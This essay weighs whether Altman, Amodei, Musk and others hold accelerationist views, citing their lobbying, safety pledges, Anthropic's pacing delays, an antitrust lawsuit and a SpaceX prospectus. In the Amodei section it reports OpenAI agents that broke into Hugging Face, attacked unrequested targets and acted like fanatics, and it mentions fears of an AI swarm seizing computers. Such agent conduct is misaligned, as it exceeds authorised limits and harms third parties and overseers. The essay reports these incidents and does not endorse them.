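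Altman acknowledges in the April principles that buying so much computing power on a relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity. The belief may be real, but the spending is weak evidence of it because most of the money belongs to other people. OpenAI must keep growing to pay for these contracts, so any slowdown would cost it more, which makes his later support for one a little more persuasive.

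The pace of OpenAI's releases fits the race dynamic better than a belief in speed for its own sake. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, with several other models in between. In November Google released Gemini 3, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 followed ten days later. In April 2025 OpenAI had stated in its safety policy that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

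OpenAI had already failed to keep its most expensive safety promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In CSET's terms, this was an instalment cost, a commitment to spend over time. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received the computing power. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and the company disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

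OpenAI began as a non-profit and gradually moved towards the structure of an ordinary business. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit. In late 2024 it proposed that the non-profit give up control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October it removed the caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the board and held about 26 per cent of the shares.

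Profit explains all of this without any doctrine, since investors will pay more for unlimited returns. It explains Altman less well, because he told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. He does own shares in companies that do business with it, and says he disclosed these conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Brockman and Sutskever questioned his motives in 2017, when he was considering a run for governor of California. According to a trial exhibit reported by the Mendocino Voice, they asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it affected his political goals. The four explanations leave out personal ambition, which predicts much of what he has done, including his habit of agreeing with whoever is in the room.

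OpenAI's lobbying has mostly been accelerationist in the policy sense. The company opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks, and said it preferred federal rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws, citing competition with China. Its spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

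Altman had given mainly to Democrats for years before he personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, as several other technology leaders or their companies also did. The day after the inauguration, he was at the White House when Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in data centres. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in addition to their gifts to Leading the Future. Such gifts would be useful to executives who need permits, power stations and export licences, whatever their beliefs.

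### The October dismissals

At the start of October 2026, less than three weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators permanent access, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped run the programme that wrote safety cases.

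*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both accounts of the firings. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons.

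Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was her access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given the access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over keeping AI systems monitorable, and they write that board members and senior executives knew this. They deny leaking anything to the press, and fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to cut back METR's access.

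Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still making up its rules for the investigation, so someone could break a rule that nobody had clearly stated. An accelerationist company might want to get rid of such people, but so might a frightened one about to sell shares, or one that really had lost confidence in three employees. The better test is whether METR keeps the access that Altman promised. If it does, OpenAI's account becomes more plausible, and if the access shrinks, the researchers' account does.

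### Conduct, policy and doctrine

| Claim | Altman, 2023 to 2025 | Altman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | Yes: AI improves the research that improves AI | Yes, and it is a reason for care |
| The speeding up | Yes, so that the later stages can be slow | Up to a limit that rises with safety |
| The harm done by brakes | Wanted licences in 2023, called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025 | Wants common rules for leading companies |
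| The break with the present order | In part: capitalism may change, daily life goes on | In part: governments may need "new economic models" |
| The dispensability of the human | No | No: people must stay in control |

The break with the present order is the hardest of the five to judge. In February 2023 Altman said he could imagine ways that AI "breaks capitalism", though he also called capitalism the least bad system so far and hoped for a better one (Bove, 2023). Two years earlier he had proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on privately held land, to fund a dividend for every American adult. Andreessen would oppose this, and Williams and Srnicek might consider it a start. The proposal would be a large reform, but it would leave companies, markets and elections in place.

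Altman's conduct is as accelerationist as anyone's. He also favoured accelerationist policy for most of 2024 and 2025, but has since moved towards binding rules, provided they are federal and apply to his rivals. Accelerationist doctrine does not fit him, however, because it would have led him to oppose a licence in 2023 and a joint slowdown in 2026, and he supported both. The race between AI developers and his long-held belief that someone will build AGI anyway, so it had better be OpenAI, explain most of his record. Money and ambition explain the changes of position that safety concerns do not.

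Private messages in which Altman welcomed the replacement of human beings would be strong evidence that he is an accelerationist, since he would have had no audience to please. It would also be strong evidence if he refused to sign an enforceable agreement to slow AI development that covered Chinese companies and subjected every company to inspection. If he signed one, or backed a specific bill with penalties large enough to affect OpenAI, his statements about slowing down would be more credible than they are now. How he used a clear lead over competitors would also help show his views, but OpenAI has not had one recently.

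## Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which compete with OpenAI's to be the most capable in the world. Amodei also warns, at greater length than any of his rivals, that such models could cause a catastrophe. He was working on the dangers of AI in 2016, before he had a company to promote, whereas Altman came late to the idea of slowing down. Amodei's record is therefore useful for judging whether someone can sincerely fear a technology while racing to build it.

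### A calculated bet

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, which describes the company's strategy as "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others, a clear example of the belief in a careful leader.

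The bet could fail if powerful AI would arrive much later without Anthropic's help, or if Anthropic turns out to be no more careful than the companies it overtakes. It could also fail if Anthropic speeds up its rivals so much that the harm from the faster pace outweighs the benefit of its caution.

Amodei argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Something similar happened publicly in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access and Altman promised to match the offer the same day. OpenAI dismissed its main contact with one of those evaluators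 less than three weeks later, so it is easier for a rival to make the same promise than to carry it out.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can pull the others upward more strongly, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started the race anyway, and Amodei has since said that holding Claude back probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer chatbots. By the spring of 2024 Anthropic was releasing models that many testers ranked above GPT-4. This disappointed some early supporters, who had understood that the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward.

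In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026, and *Time* magazine reported that it would now delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's argument that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. This argument would also suit a company that wanted an excuse never to stop. But the new condition sets out when Anthropic should slow down, and by September 2026 even a critic, the political scientist Dave Karpf, thought Anthropic was winning.

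### From loving grace to a slower pace

Amodei described AI's potential benefits in "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024. He explained that he usually talked about risks because people could still change how large they were, whereas market forces would deliver most of the benefits without his help. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps as early as 2026, which might achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He hoped this would prevent or cure most diseases and double the human lifespan.

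The essay describes a version of the loop that has limits. Amodei asks how much each area would gain from extra intelligence, as an economist might ask how much a farm would gain from extra workers. He often finds that something else would soon hold progress back. Cells divide at their own speed, and a trial of a drug against a slow disease takes years no matter how clever its designers are. Amodei expects many of these obstacles to remain for a long time, whereas Land's process breaks through them.

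Amodei also wanted democracies to get ahead in AI. He proposed that a coalition of them secure the supply of advanced chips, scale up quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. The plan would speed up AI development in democracies and slow it among their adversaries. It was also good for business, and six weeks later Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic.

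Amodei's 2026 essays are darker. In January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay on how AI might go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the coming years as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors on its own, but still advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", a phrase Lawfare highlights. By June he wanted compulsory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

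Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens with Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei thinks governments are similarly slow in responding to AI. Nick Land had also said that acceleration leaves politics no time to deliberate, but he concluded that politics was finished, whereas Amodei concludes that it has to move faster.

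In September, Amodei called for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that two things convinced him. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next AI. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like fanatics devoted to their group, sacrificing themselves for its success and attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

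Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two to do so might greatly reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for politics, since governments could have used the time after 2023 to set up the inspections he now wants.

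Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping their controls on chip exports. Amodei says that companies could do this without losing their commercial advantage or America its lead. His proposal to slow down together while staying ahead fits the belief that a careful developer should lead.

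| Claim | "Machines of Loving Grace", 2024 | The 2026 essays |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | In part: AI speeds up science until other limits bind | Yes, and it could outrun human control |
| The speeding up | Yes, for medicine and for democracies | No: companies must slow down |
| The harm done by brakes | In part: delay costs lives | In part: a full halt would be harmful, but laws are necessary |
| The break with the present order | In part: today's economy may stop making sense | In part: large-scale disruption of work |
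| The dispensability of the human | No | No |

Amodei and Andreessen agree that if AI is delayed, people will die who could have been saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Andreessen concludes that slowing AI is a form of murder, while Amodei weighs the deaths from delay against the danger from AI. A year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Not every bad outcome would kill everyone, but someone with that estimate can easily believe that delaying a year to be careful is justified.

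### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to slow itself down. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

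Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training because it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, not because of any actual or suspected incident. He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

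Anthropic's six-week training delay gives the rest of the world much less than six weeks of extra time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic's scientists can keep testing ideas and start the training run with better ones. Amodei's stated purpose was better security and alignment, so the estimate does not show that the delay failed.

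The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it interrupts a loop in which a company uses each new model to help build the next. Researchers spend about an eighth of their time without the best model if a new one appears every four months, and almost half if one appears every month, so the wait slows the loop more as the loop speeds up. Lifland's group estimates that keeping the wait throughout AI's takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

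Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group expects this wait to delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Anthropic has therefore taken on between a sixth and a quarter of the burden it recommends for the whole industry. This might be hypocrisy, but it might also be the behavior of a reluctant racer that will accept a heavy burden only if its competitors do too.

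Anthropic can recover some of the cost by using chips that are not busy with pretraining to serve customers. The release pause costs more because it delays revenue from a new model, but Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough. The 14-day wait recurs with every model, so it would be the best evidence of sincerity if the company keeps to it.

The announcement is strong evidence that Amodei is not an accelerationist. If, as before, 20 of 100 founders are accelerationists, and 5 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the others would have taken these steps in Anthropic's position, then one accelerationist and 24 others would have done so. The probability that such a founder is an accelerationist falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The percentages are invented, but anyone who prefers a higher probability has to explain why an accelerationist would ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development.

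One explanation is that slowing AI development now can speed it up in the long run. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) expresses this idea in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident can set an industry back for decades, as nuclear power's history suggests, so an accelerationist might accept a short delay to avoid a long one, but would abandon it once it no longer sped up progress overall. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a commitment that Rao's accelerationist could not make.

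Lifland thinks Amodei has not gone far enough. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks a year or two, used well, would help greatly. Most of their disagreement about China follows from their disagreement about how hard alignment is.

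### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei's September essay was the closest the industry has come to a real offer to slow down together. Companies might break the law by accepting it, a risk that the hypothetical offer in the race game did not carry. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

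The Sherman Act of 1890 could be an obstacle to an agreement among AI companies to improve their products more slowly. Its first section forbids agreements that restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because it considered cheap engineering dangerous. The Court held that nobody may defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would seem to be making a similar argument.

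On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that slower progress would reduce the value of the subscriptions they pay for. They want to represent other subscribers across the country and are asking for three times their damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

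The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret minutes. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the proposal, and the friendly replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis are the acceptance. They use the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

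The plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and each company may slow down for its own reasons. The plaintiffs do not object to companies lobbying together for regulation or for an exemption. According to Stan, they also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so a court could accept everything in Amodei's essay and still rule against him.

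The suit also exposes an ambiguity in the race game. Companies that secretly agree to raise their prices are escaping a prisoner's dilemma too, and if all the leading companies trained fewer models and charged the same, they would save a great deal of money. Their willingness to slow down together therefore does not prove that they care about safety. The kind of inspection a company accepts is better evidence. Members of a cartel need to check one another's output, but they gain nothing from outsiders who sit in the office and report safety incidents. Amodei made such outsiders the first step of his plan and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others.

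Karpf doubts that this is worth much. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas nobody can punish Anthropic for ignoring an evaluator. Karpf is right about the present arrangement. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers the objection by calling for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models.

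Prospects for a waiver are poor. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a narrow exemption, but the exemption concerns sharing information about threats, not the pace of development. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing lawyers and economists opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

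If so, the waiver could become an excuse not to slow down. A company can earn credit by offering to slow down if the government grants permission, knowing that it won't. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But Anthropic did not wait for permission before the November delay, even though the lack of permission would have been a good excuse not to delay.

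### Safety rules as a moat

Trump administration officials call the request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from a profitable company. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies sought a "broad exemption", whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. The president, seemingly puzzled, asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question conflicts with the officials' charge, since rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors.

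The charge still deserves an answer, because safety rules often favour large companies. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to stay in a small group of dominant companies unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Some laws exempt companies below a certain revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden in practice.

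The argument over Chinese open models made the charge more specific. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, complained about the threat to the leading laboratories' profits, but Anthropic has as much to lose, since it sells access to closed models. Anthropic also had a grievance against Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, which it had accused in February of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Amodei wants tighter controls on the chips such companies need and, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supports three bills for that purpose.

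There is also a safety case against powerful open models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic decided to hold back its models until their misuse filters improve, which would make little sense if anyone could remove the filters. Anthropic therefore has reasons of both belief and self-interest to oppose strong Chinese open models, so its opposition is not evidence of either motive.

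Other parts of Amodei's programme fit the moat theory badly. He wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would instead ask for one federal law that overrode state laws and shielded anyone who complied from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often hard on Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability.

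The proposed speed limit would even reduce the leading companies' advantage, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones and so gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, and a 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. Profit might explain support for the chip controls, which would protect the lead, but it does not explain why Anthropic would volunteer to give up part of it.

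Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the moat theory because Amodei's essays concede so much to his opponents and read as if he feels obliged to warn people. A skilful advertiser could write that way too, so the liability rules are better evidence of his motives than the prose. An offer to relax the chip controls in return for a slowdown in China that inspectors could verify would be stronger evidence still, but Amodei has so far insisted on keeping the controls.

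### Racing to the top

Anthropic's conduct is harder to defend than its lobbying. Mowshowitz says the company is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not consider the company's earlier proposal for a global brake "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

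Karpf makes the point about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is ready to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI, yet not concerned enough to delay the share offering. Public shareholders will expect growth, and will make every later delay harder to justify. (Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens greed as an explanation but leaves the pressure from shareholders as it was.)

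Amodei can reply that a company without revenue has no influence, and that stopping would leave the field to people who worry less. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who fears AI catastrophe, accepted a similar argument when he backed Anthropic. But this argument justifies being near the frontier much better than being first. Amodei admits in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. He does not estimate how much less, and the case for leading depends on that difference. If recruits and customers would reward a responsible company in second place almost as well, Anthropic could have had most of the benefit while speeding up the field much less.

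Anthropic has been accelerationist in the conduct sense for most of its history, and Amodei comes close to saying so, but in the policy sense it is nearly the opposite. It had already announced some temporary changes of pace by early September, and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler suggested a way to judge whether its conduct was changing. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The six-week delay was ad hoc, but the 14-day wait is at least predictable, and the evaluators now inside the company could verify it.

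### Contented machines

Three days before Amodei's September essay, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If he is right, some people in the industry have reached the fifth claim, that humans are dispensable, independently of Nick Land.

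The reasoning Amodei fears can be reconstructed from total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Suppose that each of 8 billion people enjoys one unit, and that a future full of contented AIs would contain 1,000 billion. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that future and a 90 per cent chance of an empty universe has an expected value of 100 billion units, more than twelve times what humanity has now. Someone who judges outcomes only by the total should take the gamble. This person would let humanity disappear out of concern for well-being, whereas Land would do so because capital does not need humans.

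Anthropic's public writing suggests that it does not want machines to replace people, though its background and research make it an obvious target for that suspicion. Several of its early backers and employees came from effective altruism, where utilitarian ideas are common, and it employs researchers to study whether its models have welfare. But someone can care whether machines suffer, as many people do about farm animals, without wanting them to replace humans. Amodei's essays are about human lives, and his hopes for AI begin with treating human diseases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also tells it to put human oversight of AI ahead of its own wider ethical judgement for the present.

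Utilitarians also have a well-known argument for going slowly. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone maximizing total well-being, cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future is so large. On this reasoning, a utilitarian at an AI company should be especially willing to support a pause.

But Bostrom's argument does not refute Hendrycks's charge. The future is lost, in this sense, only if nothing of value fills it. A utilitarian who was confident that the AIs would be happy would not see it as a loss if they replaced humanity, and would have little reason to delay for humanity's sake. The danger comes from people who combine utilitarian reasoning with confidence about what machines feel. Nobody has good grounds for such confidence yet, and Amodei has not claimed any.

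Hendrycks has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so a suspicious reader could attribute his warning to self-interest as readily as Amodei's critics attribute Amodei's to the same motive. Hendrycks could still be right about the staff. Outsiders cannot easily observe private opinions inside a company, but those opinions would show in its decisions. Hendrycks would have evidence for his claim if Anthropic relaxed human control over its models for the models' own benefit before anyone could establish that they had experiences.

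## Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the internet telephone service Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 although he thought advanced AI might end humanity. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade while funding its development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that superintelligence was close and dangerous, then started a hedge fund to invest in it. All three would probably look like AI enthusiasts to someone who knew only what they own.

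### Expecting speed and wanting it

People who buy AI shares usually expect AI to advance, but they may not want it to. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $150 if AI advances quickly and $50 if it stalls. If two investors both put the chance of quick progress at 70 per cent, the share's expected value for each is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = $120. Both have reason to buy, even if one wants AI to advance quickly and the other fears it.

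Fear of extinction does not change the decision. If the second investor also sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, the share's expected value falls to $108 and that of $100 in cash falls to $90, because both would be worthless in that event. The share is still worth a fifth more than the cash, as it would be at any probability of extinction short of certainty. A smaller disaster could change the decision, because an accident that led governments to shut down the industry would ruin AI shares but not cash. A portfolio can therefore reveal fear of a ban or a crash much more easily than fear of extinction.

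### Musk's warnings and his companies

Musk bought a stake in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, before Google took it over in 2014. He said that year that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought this increasingly probable. Altman used the same image three years later.

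In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift was small for him, but it is better evidence that he was worried about AI than anything he signed in 2023, because he made it before he had an AI laboratory to promote. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces Musk's $10 million gift |
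| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause |
| 29 March 2023 | *Time* reports that Musk has signed it |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces xAI to the public |
| 22 September 2023 | Six months after the date on the letter |
| November 2023 | xAI launches its first model, Grok-1 |

Perrigo (2023) reported Musk's signature in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, a week after the letter's date. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important laboratory, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit.

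More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Four of the experts whose work the letter cited were unhappy about it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Musk had set up xAI 13 days before the date on the letter. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no system yet. Its first model appeared after the six months were over, and xAI ranked it below GPT-4. If every laboratory had complied, OpenAI would have stopped training more powerful models for six months while Musk hired engineers and bought chips. By the likelihood reasoning used for the 100 founders, his signature is poor evidence of his motives, because he would have signed whether he feared AI or wanted to catch up.

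In July 2023 Musk said that he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He took a greater risk in August 2024 by supporting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, which he called a tough decision. The bill would have bound xAI as well as its rivals, and it could have become law, since the legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it. A cynic could argue that Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, enjoyed opposing the company.

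Musk's estimate of the danger has been high throughout. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, but thought the likely benefits outweighed it. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." The remark suggests that he no longer thought he might prevent such an outcome by holding back, though it is still not a wish for humans to disappear.

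### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. It set out its case in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June. Two days later, its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares, which would raise $75 billion at the expected price of $135 each.

A company that sells shares through a prospectus takes a legal risk that Musk does not take when he posts on X. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive, whereas someone who sues over a post generally has to show intent or recklessness. Posts can still lead to penalties. After Musk claimed on Twitter in 2018 to have "funding secured" to take Tesla private, he and Tesla each paid $20 million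 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2023 a jury cleared him in a shareholder lawsuit over the claim.

The law also covers statements of belief. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement is false if the speaker does not hold it, and can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it, but is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. This gives some weight to SpaceX's statement that it believes AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI", since the company would be liable if its executives privately did not believe it. But "rapidly" gives no date, so the statement would be hard to challenge in court.

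SpaceX treats AGI as a source of demand for its machines. It writes that the value of an AGI system would come from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence", which would take enormous computing power, so companies with cheap power will have an advantage. It also expects the industry to move towards "recursive self-improving learning that minimizes human intervention", and mentions this because such learning uses a great many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Amodei expects the same development but cites it as a reason to slow down, so the forecast alone does not show whether someone welcomes it.

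The filing echoes accelerationism in other ways. SpaceX describes a loop in which more users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Its stated goal is "Kardashev Type II status", which means using as much energy as a star emits. Verdon measures progress on the same scale. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit each year. At that rate, reaching 10^26 watts would take a million billion years, so the goal is aspirational.

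SpaceX wants to settle other planets partly to keep humans from going extinct as the dinosaurs did. It lists asteroids, volcanoes, changes in the sun and global wars as dangers, but not AI, which Musk called humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. The company's 25-point summary of its main risks includes orbital debris, chip shortages and Musk's control of the board, but not losing control of an AI system. Elsewhere it warns of "AI deception", sexual deepfakes and errors by AI agents.

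The omission is only weak evidence that Musk has stopped worrying, because companies list risks largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. But it does show that he did not insist on giving prospective investors a warning he had repeated for years.

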